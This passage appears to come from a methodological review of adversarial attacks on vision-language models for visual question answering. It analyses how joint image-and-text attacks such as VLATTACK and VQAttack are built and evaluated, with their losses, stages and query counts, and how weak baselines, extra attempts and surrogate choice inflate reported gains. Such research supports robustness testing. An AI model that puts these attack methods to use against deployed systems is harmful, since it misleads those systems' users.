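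*The Power of Decaying Steps*, a 2026 conference paper, did put one optimiser, MDCS, into several joint attacks. MDCS replaces PGD's uniform step with one scaled separately for each pixel value, by a factor that can fall during the search but never rise. The paper reports attack success rates for first-place caption retrieval on Flickr30K, using images built on CLIP with a vision transformer and transferred to ALBEF. SGA succeeded on 21.58% and DRA, a newer joint attack, on 27.95%. With MDCS, SGA rose to 29.30%, above ordinary DRA. A reader who saw only the last two figures could easily attribute SGA's lead to its handling of text instead of the change of optimiser.

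The same paper reports results on VQA itself for attacks that have full access to the vision encoder and change only the image. The figures below are percent accuracy on TextVQA, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | PrismVLM |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 47.3 | 56.9 |
| Single-step gradient attack | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| PGD | 22.1 | 26.1 |
| Momentum | 20.9 | 26.0 |
| Momentum with MDCS | 20.9 | 22.8 |

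The single-step attack is much weaker than the others, but the iterated attacks are within about 3 points of each other. The large differences in the classifier benchmarks appear mostly when attacks are transferred to other models. On the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients, even Wang and colleagues' basic iterated attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. Using an old optimiser is therefore a minor flaw when the attacker has full access to the model, but it could be a serious one in a transfer experiment.

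### Lessons from failed defences

The best-documented cases of weak attacks misleading researchers come from papers on defences. If an attack fails to find an adversarial image, the model looks robust even when such images exist. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) lists a defence based on randomness that kept 36% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 1% under stronger attacks.

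Attacks designed for a specific defence can still be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested with such attacks. Using only well-known tools, they reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure. Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers, but each required a suitable loss and careful tuning. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, later devised a test for weak attacks. They modify a network slightly so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example. An attack that can't find it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original evaluation failed this test.

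If the image attack is weak, the image input will look robust and changing the text will look necessary. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide to testing defences, warns that running even the best existing attacks with default settings is not enough. It recommends trying several step sizes, starting from random points, and checking that doubling the number of steps would not raise the success rate. It also advises against using several nearly identical attacks. Testing momentum and scale-invariant versions of SSAP is more informative than testing SSAP alone, but they all use the same loss and could fail for the same reason.

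The guide further recommends scoring attacks example by example instead of comparing averages. Applied here, the image-only result would be the share of questions on which at least one of the image attacks succeeds:

$$I_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\, \mathbb{1}\{f(a(I_i),\, T_i) \neq y_i\}$$

where 𝒜 is the set of image attacks and *a*(*I<sub>i</sub>*) is the altered version of image *i*. This can be well above the best single attack in a table, if different attacks succeed on different questions. It also takes more attempts per question, which the joint attack would need to have as well.

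### The rivals in VQA experiments

The VQAttack experiments by Yin and colleagues included three image-only baselines (DR, FDA and SSP), which disturb a network's intermediate features, and one text-only baseline, BERT-Attack. The table shows success rates on VQAv2 in percent. VLMo is another pre-trained model, shown here in base and large sizes.

| Attack | Input changed | ViLT | ALBEF | TCL | VLMo base | VLMo large |
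|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-Attack | Text | 15.16 | 8.24 | 8.96 | 10.16 | 11.72 |
| DR | Image | 16.90 | 20.42 | 15.82 | 17.12 | 11.02 |
| FDA | Image | 20.08 | 17.72 | 16.74 | 22.16 | 9.92 |
| SSP | Image | 61.36 | 49.68 | 51.46 | 46.32 | 41.94 |
| Co-Attack | Both | 50.12 | 46.50 | 52.74 | 43.56 | 18.48 |
| VQAttack | Both | 79.00 | 75.16 | 76.46 | 75.04 | 61.60 |

VQAttack leads SSP by 18 to 29 points. If SSP had been left out, VQAttack's lead over the best image-only baseline would have been 51 to 60 points. Including one good baseline therefore reduced the apparent advantage by more than half, and nobody knows how much a better one would reduce it. SSP also beats Co-Attack on every model except TCL.

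The text baseline varies even more between experiments. BERT-Attack succeeds on 8.24% of questions against ALBEF here, but on 60.26% in the *CoGA* experiments, which also used VQAv2. Differences in the limits on wording and in the attacker's access to the victim model may explain the gap. A paper that adopted the lower figure would make text-only attacks look hardly worth trying.

One defense of short baseline lists in papers on joint attacks is that some image attacks can't run in the setting being tested. VLATTACK (Yin et al.) builds its adversarial images on a public pre-trained model, which often lacks the fine-tuned victim's final prediction layer. Image attacks that lower the score of the correct answer can't run on such a model, but DR, FDA and SSP can because they need only the features.

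This is a good reason to leave out attacks that require answer scores, but it does not apply to all the models in VLATTACK. OFA and UniTAB generate their answers word by word and keep the same structure after fine-tuning, so an attacker can compute the loss for a correct answer on the public version.

The reply also doesn't cover better optimisers. Momentum, scale invariance and resized copies change how an attack computes or uses its gradient, and that gradient can come from a feature loss as easily as from an answer score. In 2022, a year before VLATTACK, Zhang and colleagues combined momentum and scale invariance with a loss on internal representations in their retrieval experiments. VQAttack's fill-in-the-blank loss uses the correct answer without a VQA output layer, and an image-only attack could include the same term.

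The most useful baseline is the joint attack's own image component, run with the question held fixed and with the same loss, optimiser and number of steps. It is also the easiest to run, because researchers who have built a joint attack already have this component and need no labels beyond those the joint attack uses. It gives *I*<sub>new</sub> directly. VQAttack's main comparison omits this baseline, so its lead of 18 to 29 points over SSP combines the effect of changing the question with that of using a different image loss.

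## Whether the second input adds strength or only more attempts

The main results for VLATTACK, the earlier attack by Yin and colleagues, include its image component separately, but those for VQAttack do not. With the VLATTACK results, we can therefore separate the contribution of a better image attack from that of the rest of the method. The rest includes extra attempts as well as changes to the question. VLATTACK tries the image first, then the text, and changes both only if each has failed alone, so it gets several chances at every question, while an image-only rival gets one.

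### The three stages of VLATTACK

Let *F* be the public pre-trained model on which the attacker builds the altered images. The image component, called the block-wise similarity attack (BSA), uses projected gradient descent on *F* to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \cos\big(F_\alpha^{i}(I),\, F_\alpha^{i}(I')\big) + \sum_{k} \cos\big(F_\beta^{k}(I,T),\, F_\beta^{k}(I',T)\big)$$

where *F<sub>α</sub>* is the image encoder, *F<sub>β</sub>* is the network that processes image and text together, and *i* and *k* run over their layers. (The full version also sums over the separate feature vectors within each layer.) Lowering the sum pushes the altered image's features away from the original ones at every depth. The attack then proceeds in three stages:

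1. The attacker runs 20 steps of BSA and submits the altered image with the original question. If the answer is wrong, the attack ends.
2. Otherwise the attacker goes back to the clean image and runs BERT-Attack on the question. Each altered question that passes the similarity filter goes to the victim with the clean image, and the first wrong answer ends the attack.
3. If all of these fail, the attacker ranks the altered questions from most to least similar to the original and works down the list, taking at most 20. The attacker submits each one with the current altered image. If the answer is still correct, the attacker runs a few more BSA steps with the altered question in place of the original and submits the new pair. The altered image then carries over to the next question on the list.

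In one example from Yin and colleagues, the question asks what a table is made of. The first two stages of the attack fail. The third starts with "What material is the table make of?", which has one wrong verb form, and runs six more steps on the image before trying "What materials is the table made of?".

This order makes sense for an attacker who wants to change as little as possible, which is the reason Yin and colleagues give for it, but it is less suitable for measuring the value of a joint attack. VLATTACK's score includes every question where changing the image alone or the text alone was enough, so it measures the success of the whole procedure rather than the effect of changing both inputs.

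The procedure also makes many more queries than its rivals. If *n* altered questions pass the filter, the attacker can submit up to

$$1 + n + 2\min(n, 20)$$

inputs to the victim. That is 10 for three altered questions and 61 for twenty, and BERT-Attack may need a few more to rank the words. An image-only attack such as BSA needs one query to check its result. So does Co-Attack, which builds a single altered pair, and part of VLATTACK's lead over it on ViLT (78.05% against 35.13%) may come from this difference.

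### Splitting VLATTACK's lead

Yin and colleagues tested each model on about 5,000 VQAv2 questions that it had answered correctly. The table shows success rates in percent. The last two columns show how many percentage points of VLATTACK's lead over the best earlier image attack are due to BSA and how many are due to the later stages.

| Victim model | Best earlier image attack | BSA (image only) | BERT-Attack (text only) | VLATTACK | Lead from BSA | Lead from later stages |
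|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViLT | 50.36 | 65.20 | 17.24 | 78.05 | 14.84 | 12.85 |
| BLIP | 11.84 | 25.04 | 21.04 | 48.78 | 13.20 | 23.74 |
| UniTAB | 41.80 | 48.40 | 14.20 | 62.20 | 6.60 | 13.80 |
| OFA | 40.02 | 54.05 | 10.22 | 78.82 | 14.03 | 24.77 |

On ViLT, a better image attack accounts for more than half of the lead. On the other three models, it accounts for about a third. Yin and colleagues report average gains of 16 to 31 points per model over the best baseline, but they do not count BSA as a baseline. Against BSA, the gain on VQAv2 is 13 to 25 points.

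That is still a large gain, and it must come from the later stages. But one of those stages attacks only the text, so its successes do not require a joint attack.

### How far separate attempts could go

The right comparison is with either-or success, *E*, the rate for an attacker who never alters both inputs. Let *I* and *T* be the two success rates and *O* the share of questions on which both attacks succeed. Then

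$$E = I + T - O, \qquad \max(I, T) \;\le\; E \;\le\; \min(I + T,\, 1)$$

*E* is lowest when one attack succeeds only on questions where the other also succeeds, and highest when the two never succeed on the same question. If the attacks succeed independently of each other, *O* = *IT*. In the table below, only the last column comes from Yin and colleagues. The other columns are calculated from their separate image and text results.

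| Victim model | Lowest possible *E* | *E* if independent | Highest possible *E* | VLATTACK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViLT | 65.2 | 71.2 | 82.4 | 78.05 |
| BLIP | 25.0 | 40.8 | 46.1 | 48.78 |
| UniTAB | 48.4 | 55.7 | 62.6 | 62.20 |
| OFA | 54.1 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 78.82 |

On ViLT and UniTAB, VLATTACK's score is below the ceiling, so separate attempts could in principle explain all of it. Its score exceeds the ceiling by 2.7 points on BLIP (about 135 questions) and 14.6 on OFA, so at least that much must come from something else.

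The explanation for ViLT and UniTAB is possible but strained. On ViLT, the text attack would have to succeed on 37% of the questions that resisted the image attack and on only 7% of those that didn't. On UniTAB the figures would be 27% and less than 1%. One would normally expect the opposite, since a question the model barely gets right should be vulnerable to both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh saw a similar pattern in image classifiers they had trained against several kinds of change. For most images, the classifier resisted either every kind or none.

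The overlap could be smaller on VQA, because when a question's wording gives away the answer, changing the image might never work but changing the wording still could. The same experiments provide a little evidence from another task, NLVR2, in which the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true. On ViLT, BSA succeeded on 52.17% of examples and BERT-Attack on 32.18%. If their successes were independent, at least one of the two would succeed on 67.6% of examples, but the full attack reached only 66.65%, even with a third stage. The two attacks therefore probably succeeded on many of the same examples.

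The bounds have a weakness because the image and text rates come from separate runs. VLATTACK's first stage has 20 image steps, but Yin and colleagues gave BSA 40 when they compared it with the full attack in an ablation (a test that removes parts of a method). If BSA also had 40 steps in the main results, VLATTACK's own first stage probably had a lower success rate than the BSA column shows.

A score above the ceiling also does not mean that changing the text was responsible. Unlike the first two stages, the third pairs an altered image with an altered question, takes more steps on the image, and makes more queries. It also begins with the mildest text changes, such as changing "made" to "make", which is a weak attack. If the answer flips after six more steps on the image, the same six steps might have flipped it with the original question too, but VLATTACK does not test this.

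### Removing one stage at a time

The ablation helps with some of this. Yin and colleagues ran four versions of the attack on OFA and UniTAB, with VQAv2 as one of the tasks for each:

1. BSA alone.
2. BSA, then BERT-Attack on the clean image. These are the first two stages of VLATTACK, and together they measure either-or success directly.
3. The same, plus one query for each pairing of the finished altered image with an altered question.
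4. The full attack, which keeps adjusting the image to suit each altered question.

Success rose with every addition. On UniTAB, the measured rate at which at least one of the separate attempts succeeded was therefore lower than the full attack's score, even though the arithmetic alone had allowed for separate attempts to explain that entire score.

The third version is the most informative because it adds no image steps. The attacker submits a pair only after the altered image has failed with the original question and the altered question has failed with the clean image. If the pair succeeds, the two changes together have fooled a model that withstood each one alone. Such joint-only successes do exist, and extra work on the image cannot explain them.

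For ViLT, the test of how to divide the 40 image steps gives similar evidence. Success fell steadily as the first stage grew from 5 steps to 40. When the first stage takes all 40 steps, the algorithm leaves none for the third, so the attack again reduces to separate attempts. Separate attempts therefore did worse than a mixture of separate and joint ones with the same number of image steps.

Yin and colleagues also varied the total number of steps from 10 to 80, always giving half to the first stage. Success improved sharply from 10 to 20 steps and was best at 40. Since doubling the steps from 40 to 80 brought no gain, the third stage probably does not work mainly by giving the image more steps.

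How much the later stages add also depends on how strong the image attack is. Yin and colleagues replaced ordinary PGD with momentum and with DI, two of the methods from research on image classifiers. The table shows percentage success rates on VQAv2.

| Victim model | Optimiser | BSA | VLATTACK | Gain from later stages | Highest possible *E* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViLT | PGD | 65.20 | 78.05 | 12.85 | 82.4 |
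| ViLT | Momentum | 65.40 | 78.77 | 13.37 | 82.6 |
| ViLT | DI | 65.94 | 78.07 | 12.13 | 83.2 |
| UniTAB | PGD | 48.40 | 62.20 | 13.80 | 62.6 |
| UniTAB | Momentum | 50.38 | 63.02 | 12.64 | 64.6 |
| UniTAB | DI | 42.74 | 61.22 | 18.48 | 56.9 |

DI weakened the image attack on UniTAB by almost 6 points but the full attack by only 1 point, because the later stages made up most of the difference. With DI, the full attack's score exceeds the either-or ceiling by 4.3 points. A researcher who chose DI would therefore report a larger benefit from changing both inputs, even with the same victim model and text attack.

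### What extra attempts are worth

So joint-only successes are real. But the third stage may still be a poor use of the attacker's queries, because the same number of new attempts on the image alone might have worked just as well. BSA starts from random noise, so each run produces a different altered image, and the attacker could submit each one.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the general problem for attacks on chatbots. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

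$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt has a *p* = 5% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 40% of the time. The success rates for the best of many attempts and for a single attempt therefore estimate different quantities, and comparing them does little to show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the best of *K* attempts show that their method beats *K* repetitions of the simple baseline.

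A modest chance of success per attempt would be enough to produce VLATTACK's results. Suppose the image and text attacks on OFA succeed independently, so 41.3% of the questions survive the first two stages. To reach 78.82% overall, the third stage has to succeed on nearly half of those. With three altered questions, it makes six queries, and six independent attempts with a 10.5% chance each would reach that rate. On BLIP, a 2.4% chance per attempt would be enough.

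The formula probably exaggerates the value of repetition in VQA. The chatbots choose their words partly at random, so repeating an identical prompt can give a new result, but most of the VQA models here return the same answer every time, so only a new input counts as a new attempt. New attempts are also not independent, so if one altered image fails, a second built with the same loss on the same surrogate is likely to fail too. Changing the question might then be valuable because it is a different kind of attempt.

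VQAttack's results suggest that queries are not essential. It reached a 79.00% success rate on ViLT, slightly higher than VLATTACK's, without querying the victim model while building the attack. However, the two attacks were tested on different samples, and it is unknown how much the text changes contributed to VQAttack's success.

How researchers count queries can change a result considerably. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) compares its method for finding inputs that make vision-language models fail with MetaRA, an older method that applies a fixed set of transformations to images and questions. With a limit of 1,000 joint queries each, VLTest found 2.8 times as many joint failures in VQA, but MetaRA had run out of combinations after about half of its queries. Per thousand queries actually made, VLTest found about 185 failures and MetaRA about 128, a ratio of 1.4.

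### A test with four arms

A fair test of whether the second input adds anything needs four versions of each example: neither input changed, only the image changed, only the text changed, and both changed. VLTest uses this design. It counts a joint failure only if the model is correct on the first three versions and wrong on the fourth, and the right answer is the same for all four. In their comparison of existing approaches, Duan and colleagues list both Co-Attack and VLATTACK as lacking these matched controls. This is fair for the full version of VLATTACK, which may never test its final altered image with the original question.

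One example pairs a photograph of donuts with the question "What color are the donuts?". The image change shifts the shading slightly, and the text change rewords the question as "Which color do these donuts have?". The model answers "brown" to the original and when either change is made alone, but "yellow" when both are made together.

The arm with neither change can catch side effects of the method. VLTest edits images by encoding them with a generative model and decoding the result. Even without a deliberate edit, this step changed the tested model's output on 4% to 9% of examples, so Duan and colleagues pass the image through it in all four arms.

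Duan and colleagues also gave each method the same number of queries, 1,000 per example, on 100 VQA examples for each of two models. The table shows confirmed failures per 1,000 queries. The last column covers randomly paired image and text changes, excluding pairs in which either change alone caused a failure.

| Model | Image only | Text only | Both, neither enough alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PaliGemma | 78.5 | 74.3 | 168.4 |
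| BEiT-3 | 71.4 | 68.0 | 149.1 |

Queries that changed both inputs caused failures at about twice the rate of queries that changed one, even after excluding failures that one change alone could have caused. This is the best available evidence that the joint attack's advantage in VQA comes from more than extra attempts. The evidence is limited because the image changes are visible edits, not faint noise, and were not optimised against the model's gradients. Each joint input also contains two full-sized changes, so the joint attack is allowed more total change than a single-input attack, as in most attack papers.

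A joint failure in this sense means only that one particular image change and one particular text change fooled the model in combination but not separately. Some other image change might have fooled it alone, so the question may not have needed a joint attack. Across all of VLTest's tasks, 1,000 image-only queries found a failure on 75.7% of examples, and 1,000 text-only queries found one on 71.0%. If these failures were independent, 93% of examples would fail to one or the other, about the same as the 92.7% on which random pairing found a joint failure. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer per question might therefore gain little from joint changes with a thousand queries available.

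#### Adding up or interacting

The four arms can also show whether two changes merely add up. Let *m* be the model's margin, the amount by which its score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the wrong answer it eventually gives. Simple addition predicts that

$$\tilde{m}_{\text{both}} = m_{\text{image}} + m_{\text{text}} - m_{\text{neither}}$$

In the earlier example of a 10-point lead, the image change alone leaves a margin of 3 and the text change alone leaves a margin of 4. If their effects add, the two changes together should leave a margin of 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so we expect a wrong answer. If the changes instead left margins of 7 and 6, the predicted margin would be 3, and a wrong answer would mean that the changes had reinforced each other. Duan and colleagues call the first case an additive failure and the second an interaction failure.

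In VQA, only 13.8% of the joint failures on PaliGemma and 15.1% on BEiT-3 were interaction failures. In the typical joint failure, the two changes together did slightly less damage than the sum of their separate effects. An additive failure is still a successful attack that neither change would have achieved alone. But papers on joint attacks often attribute their results to breaking the link between image and text, and most of these failures can be explained without that. Attacks that coordinate the two changes, such as Co-Attack and CoGA, might produce more interaction failures, but neither has been tested this way.

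#### Giving each arm the same resources

An experiment should also hold every attack to the same limits, and two other studies show ways to do this. In tests on locating objects, Weissl and colleagues gave every kind of change a severity from 0 to 1 and capped the total at 1. The single-modality searches could apply the whole total to one input, while the joint search had to divide it between the two. In several configurations the joint search still did as well or better, with smaller changes to each input. Each search stopped once it found a good enough result, so the number of queries was not fixed.

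Tramèr and Boneh compared mixed attacks with either-or success on image classifiers trained to resist both kinds of change. Their single attacks were thorough. The noise attacks used 20 to 40 random restarts, and the spatial attack tried every small rotation and shift on a grid. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, choosing the better of the noise and spatial attacks for each image caused errors on 34.3% of images, while mixing the two under a shared budget caused errors on 44.0%. For two kinds of pixel noise, the gain was much smaller, from 38.9% to 42.0%. A similar comparison for VQA, using changes to pixels and words, would answer the question about VLATTACK fairly directly.

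The simplest version would give every method the same number of queries and image steps per question. The either-or attacker would use half on the image and half on the text, while the joint attacker would use all of them on altered pairs. A more demanding version would give the either-or attacker the full number for each input. If the joint attack still won, that would be very strong evidence that combining the inputs adds strength.

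#### Comparing the same examples

Both attacks should run on the same questions, and the analysis should take this into account. McNemar's test is a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the questions on which both attacks succeed or both fail, because these can't tell the attacks apart. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions:

| | Joint attack succeeds | Joint attack fails |
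|---|---:|---:|
| Either-or attack succeeds | 520 | 50 |
| Either-or attack fails | 90 | 340 |

The joint attack succeeds on 61% of the questions and the either-or attack on 57%. Let *b* = 90 be the questions that only the joint attack wins and *c* = 50 those that only the either-or attack wins. If the attacks were equally good, *b* and *c* should be about the same. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{40^2}{140} \approx 11.4$$

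A value this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. An ordinary comparison of 61% with 57% treats the two results as coming from separate samples. It gives a probability of about 7%, which would usually count as inconclusive.

This test would not be meaningful for VLATTACK's published design, which stops at the first single-modality success. The full attack can never fail on a question where its first two stages succeed, so *c* is zero by construction, and as few as six extra successes among 5,000 questions would look statistically significant. For a meaningful test, the joint attack would have to run from the start on every question, including those where changing only the image or only the question would have succeeded. Alternatively, researchers could keep the first two stages and compare using the remaining queries on altered pairs with using them on new images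 and new questions separately. Either attack could then succeed on questions where the other fails.

McNemar's test also assumes that the examples are independent. VQAv2 usually has several questions per image, and an image that is easy to attack for one question may be easy to attack for another. Duan and colleagues avoid this dependence by drawing one example per image. They then estimate uncertainty by resampling the images 10,000 times, keeping all the results for each image together.

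## How the choice of models and datasets moves the result

Even a fair comparison of attacks may hold only for the models and questions it used. VQAttack is the clearest example because Yin and colleagues tested it and its rivals on five models and two datasets. VQAttack came first in every test, but its lead over SSP, generally the strongest image-only rival, ranged from about 1 to 32 percentage points. Two of the older attacks also swapped ranks between the datasets.

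### How VQAttack works

VQAttack is a pure transfer attack, so unlike VLATTACK it gets no feedback from the victim along the way.

The attack runs for 20 steps:

1. At every step, the attacker pushes the image's features away from the original ones at each layer, much as in the image component of VLATTACK.
2. At every step, the attacker also makes the correct answer harder to recover. The surrogate has no VQA output, but its pre-training taught it to fill in missing words. ChatGPT merges the question and a correct answer into a statement, such as "There are 6 slices of pizza", and the attacker blanks out the "6". If people gave several correct answers, each gets its own statement.
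3. At some steps, the attacker updates the image once more and then changes words in the question.

For the second part, the attacker alters the image *I′* to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}_i} \log p\big(z_{i,j} \mid Z_{i \setminus \mathcal{M}_i},\, I'\big)$$

Here *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the statement for the *i*-th correct answer, 𝓜<sub>i</sub> marks the blanked-out positions, and *p* is the probability the surrogate assigns to the missing word *z<sub>i,j</sub>*.

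Joint updates are infrequent because questions are short and because, according to Yin and colleagues, frequent word changes make the image gradients fluctuate. If a question has *w* informative words (those left after removing words like "the") and the attack has *M* steps, a joint update happens every ⌊*M*/(*w* + 1)⌋ steps. With three informative words and 20 steps, joint updates happen at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20. The attacker works down a ranked list of substitutes and keeps each one that leaves the sentence similarity above 0.95, so a single update can replace several words.

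Yin and colleagues also added these parts one at a time on three surrogate-victim pairs. The joint updates had a higher success rate on every pair than a version that altered only the image. This is some evidence that VQAttack benefits from altering the text too, but each joint update also includes an extra change to the image, so the text changes may not account for the whole gain. The fill-in-the-blank loss usually helped as well. The exception was an attack built on VLMo base and transferred to ViLT, where the loss slightly lowered success on TextVQA, so the value of even one component can depend on the model and the dataset.

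### Similar and dissimilar surrogates

In the main experiment, each of the five models served as the surrogate for attacks on the other four, which gives 20 pairs. In a separate experiment, the surrogate was the pre-trained version of the victim, and the two differed only in the final prediction layer. All the methods used DI to help the altered images transfer. BERT-Attack needs to query a model, so Yin and colleagues let it query the VQA version of the surrogate and then tested the altered question on the victim.

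The table shows VQAttack's success rates on VQAv2, in percent. The diagonal gives the results for a victim's own pre-trained version.

| Surrogate | ViLT | ALBEF | TCL | VLMo base | VLMo large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViLT | 79.00 | 30.36 | 27.96 | 25.72 | 25.98 |
| ALBEF | 21.60 | 75.16 | 61.32 | 42.32 | 25.98 |
| TCL | 21.80 | 58.42 | 76.46 | 47.48 | 30.46 |
| VLMo base | 18.70 | 48.06 | 43.62 | 75.04 | 30.82 |
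| VLMo large | 13.08 | 37.48 | 32.96 | 33.78 | 61.60 |

ViLT is the easiest of the five models to fool when the attacker uses pre-trained ViLT as the surrogate model, with an attack success rate of 79.00%. With any other surrogate, it is the hardest to fool, with success rates from 13.08% to 21.80%. The choice of surrogate can therefore change whether a paper ranks ViLT as the least or the most robust model.

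Among pairs of different models, attacks transfer best between ALBEF and TCL, which have the same structure and differ only in their pre-training tasks. Yin and colleagues attribute ViLT's poor results as a surrogate to its unusual structure and pre-training. ViLT processes images with a single linear layer before the shared network, instead of a deep image encoder.

But structure can't be the whole explanation. Like ViLT, VLMo base has a shallow image encoder (one layer) and a 12-layer multimodal encoder. Yet attacks built on it fooled ALBEF, which has a 12-layer image encoder, far more often than they fooled ViLT (48.06% against 18.70%). Similar training may matter more than similar structure, though five models are too few to separate the two effects.

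The surrogate also affects how much a joint attack appears to help. On VQAv2, with the same attacks and limits, VQAttack leads SSP by 5.5 points when the attacker builds on ViLT and attacks ALBEF, and by 25.9 points when the attacker builds on ALBEF and attacks TCL. If both pairs are realistic, neither number is a better estimate of the benefit.

Yin and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more robust, because attacks built on VLMo large succeeded less often on average than attacks built on VLMo base (25.51% against 29.33%). Those attacks used the two models as surrogates, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well either model withstands an attack. Better evidence is that VQAttack, with TCL as the surrogate, fooled VLMo large on 30.46% of examples and VLMo base on 47.48%.

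However, the pattern may not extend beyond this pair. Guan and colleagues found no clear relation between size and robustness in their experiments with JMTFA. In the QAVA experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked two versions of InstructBLIP, one with a smaller FlanT5 language model and one with a larger. The VQA score fell from 74.54 to 34.31 with the smaller model and from 73.02 to 34.32 with the larger. Their attack changed only the image, so a larger language model may have done nothing to protect the part under attack.

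#### A repeated set of results

Some of the results for VLMo large need caution. On VQAv2, attacks built on ViLT and ALBEF have the same success rates to two decimal places for six of the seven methods. Only SSP differs, at 13.08% from ViLT and 21.56% from ALBEF. Two such different surrogates are unlikely to produce six identical results, so this is probably a copying error. The identical figures appear in two copies of the paper.

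VQAttack's figure of 25.98% seems to fit ALBEF better. If it were for a VLMo model instead, the attack, built on ViLT, would be about equally effective against both sizes of VLMo. But on TextVQA it fooled the large one less than half as often as the smaller one (8.40% against 19.50%). Yin and colleagues released their code with the conference version in March 2024, so other researchers can rerun these pairs.

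### When the order of two attacks reverses

The image-only SSP has a higher success rate than the joint Co-Attack for 15 of the 20 pairs on VQAv2, but for only 9 on TextVQA. The repeated results could change the VQAv2 count by about one, too little to remove the difference.

The ranking of SSP and Co-Attack reverses most clearly between datasets when attacks are built on ALBEF and transferred to TCL. SSP succeeds on 35.46% of examples on VQAv2, against 27.24% for Co-Attack, but on TextVQA it succeeds on only 13.10%, against 20.50%. When attacks are transferred from TCL to ALBEF, SSP leads by 5 to 6 points on both datasets, so the ranking also depends on which model the attacker can inspect.

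The next table gives the average success rates over the 20 pairs, in percent, calculated from the individual results.

| Attack | Input changed | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BERT-Attack | Text | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| SSP | Image | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| Co-Attack | Both | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| VQAttack | Both | 33.9 | 23.5 |

Changing the image is much less effective on TextVQA than on VQAv2, while changing the text is slightly more effective. Co-Attack's effectiveness drops less than SSP's, presumably because it doesn't depend on the image alone. When ViLT is the victim, BERT-Attack beats SSP for all four surrogates on TextVQA but loses to it for all four on VQAv2. ViLT is therefore more vulnerable to changes in the text on TextVQA and to changes in the image on VQAv2, at least with these two attacks.

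Averaging over both datasets hides this. Over all 40 results, SSP leads Co-Attack by 16.4% to 14.8%, which looks like a small but general advantage for changing only the image. Yin and colleagues summarise VQAttack with such averages. For example, their 22.49% for ViLT as the surrogate combines 27.5% on VQAv2 with 17.5% on TextVQA.

VQAttack beats both SSP and Co-Attack on all 20 pairs on each dataset, so the reversal is not evidence against joint attacks in general. But the best joint attack available in 2023 mostly did not beat changing only the image on VQAv2, and the two were nearly tied on TextVQA.

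### How much of this could be chance

With a true success rate *p* and *n* randomly chosen examples, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack's true success rate is 20%, the standard error on TextVQA's 1,000 examples is about 1.3 percentage points, so the measured rate would fall between about 17.5% and 22.5% in 95% of samples. On the larger VQAv2 sample, the standard error is about half a point.

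Yin and colleagues say their VQAv2 sample has 6,000 examples, but their success rates fit 5,000 better. All of the VQAv2 rates are possible with 5,000 examples, and many are impossible with 6,000. For example, 75.16% is exactly 3,758 out of 5,000, while the nearest possible rates with 6,000 examples are 75.15% and 75.17%. The difference in sample size hardly affects the standard errors. Three text-only rates on TextVQA, such as 7.82%, are also impossible with 1,000 examples, but they aren't part of the comparison between SSP and Co-Attack.

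The reversal from ALBEF to TCL is too large to be sampling error. Co-Attack's lead on TextVQA is 7.4 points, more than four times its standard error, and SSP's lead on VQAv2 is even larger relative to its standard error. Many of the other gaps are small. In the table below, a gap is marked as clear if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The standard errors are calculated using 5,000 examples for VQAv2 and treating the two attacks as if they ran on separate samples.

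| Result | Pairs on VQAv2 | Pairs on TextVQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| SSP clearly ahead | 13 | 2 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 11 |
| Co-Attack clearly ahead | 1 | 7 |

This makes the contrast between the datasets sharper than the count of 15 against 9. On TextVQA, most of SSP's nine wins are small enough to be noise, while most of Co-Attack's eleven are too large for that. With 40 comparisons, one or two gaps would probably pass this test by chance. The published rates also aren't enough to run a paired test such as McNemar's.

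Testing more questions would reduce the sampling error but would not make the models more representative. The 20 pairs come from only five models, or three families if ALBEF and TCL count as one and the two sizes of VLMo as another. The pairs also reuse the same questions. Fifteen wins out of 20 are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if the pairs were independent.

### Answers the model can guess

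An attack that only destroys visual information can't change an answer that the model guesses from the question alone, and VQAv2 still has many guessable answers after balancing. Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find a similar image with a different answer, but the workers could not do so for 22% of the original questions. For example, it is hard to find a banana that isn't yellow. For about another 9%, the new image had the same most common answer as the old one.

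Suppose a model has accuracy *a* with the image and *b* without it, and that it also gets the questions it can guess right when it sees the image. An attack that does no more than blind the model can then turn at most this share of its correct answers wrong:

$$1 - \frac{b}{a}$$

The formula can be compared with an experiment in *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *VEAttack* attacked the vision encoders of three chat-style models (OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5) with an image budget of 4/255 and no access to the question. The attack lowered the average VQA score from 33.3 to 8.1 on TextVQA, a loss of 75.7%, and from 66.2 to 36.3 on VQAv2, a loss of 45.2%.

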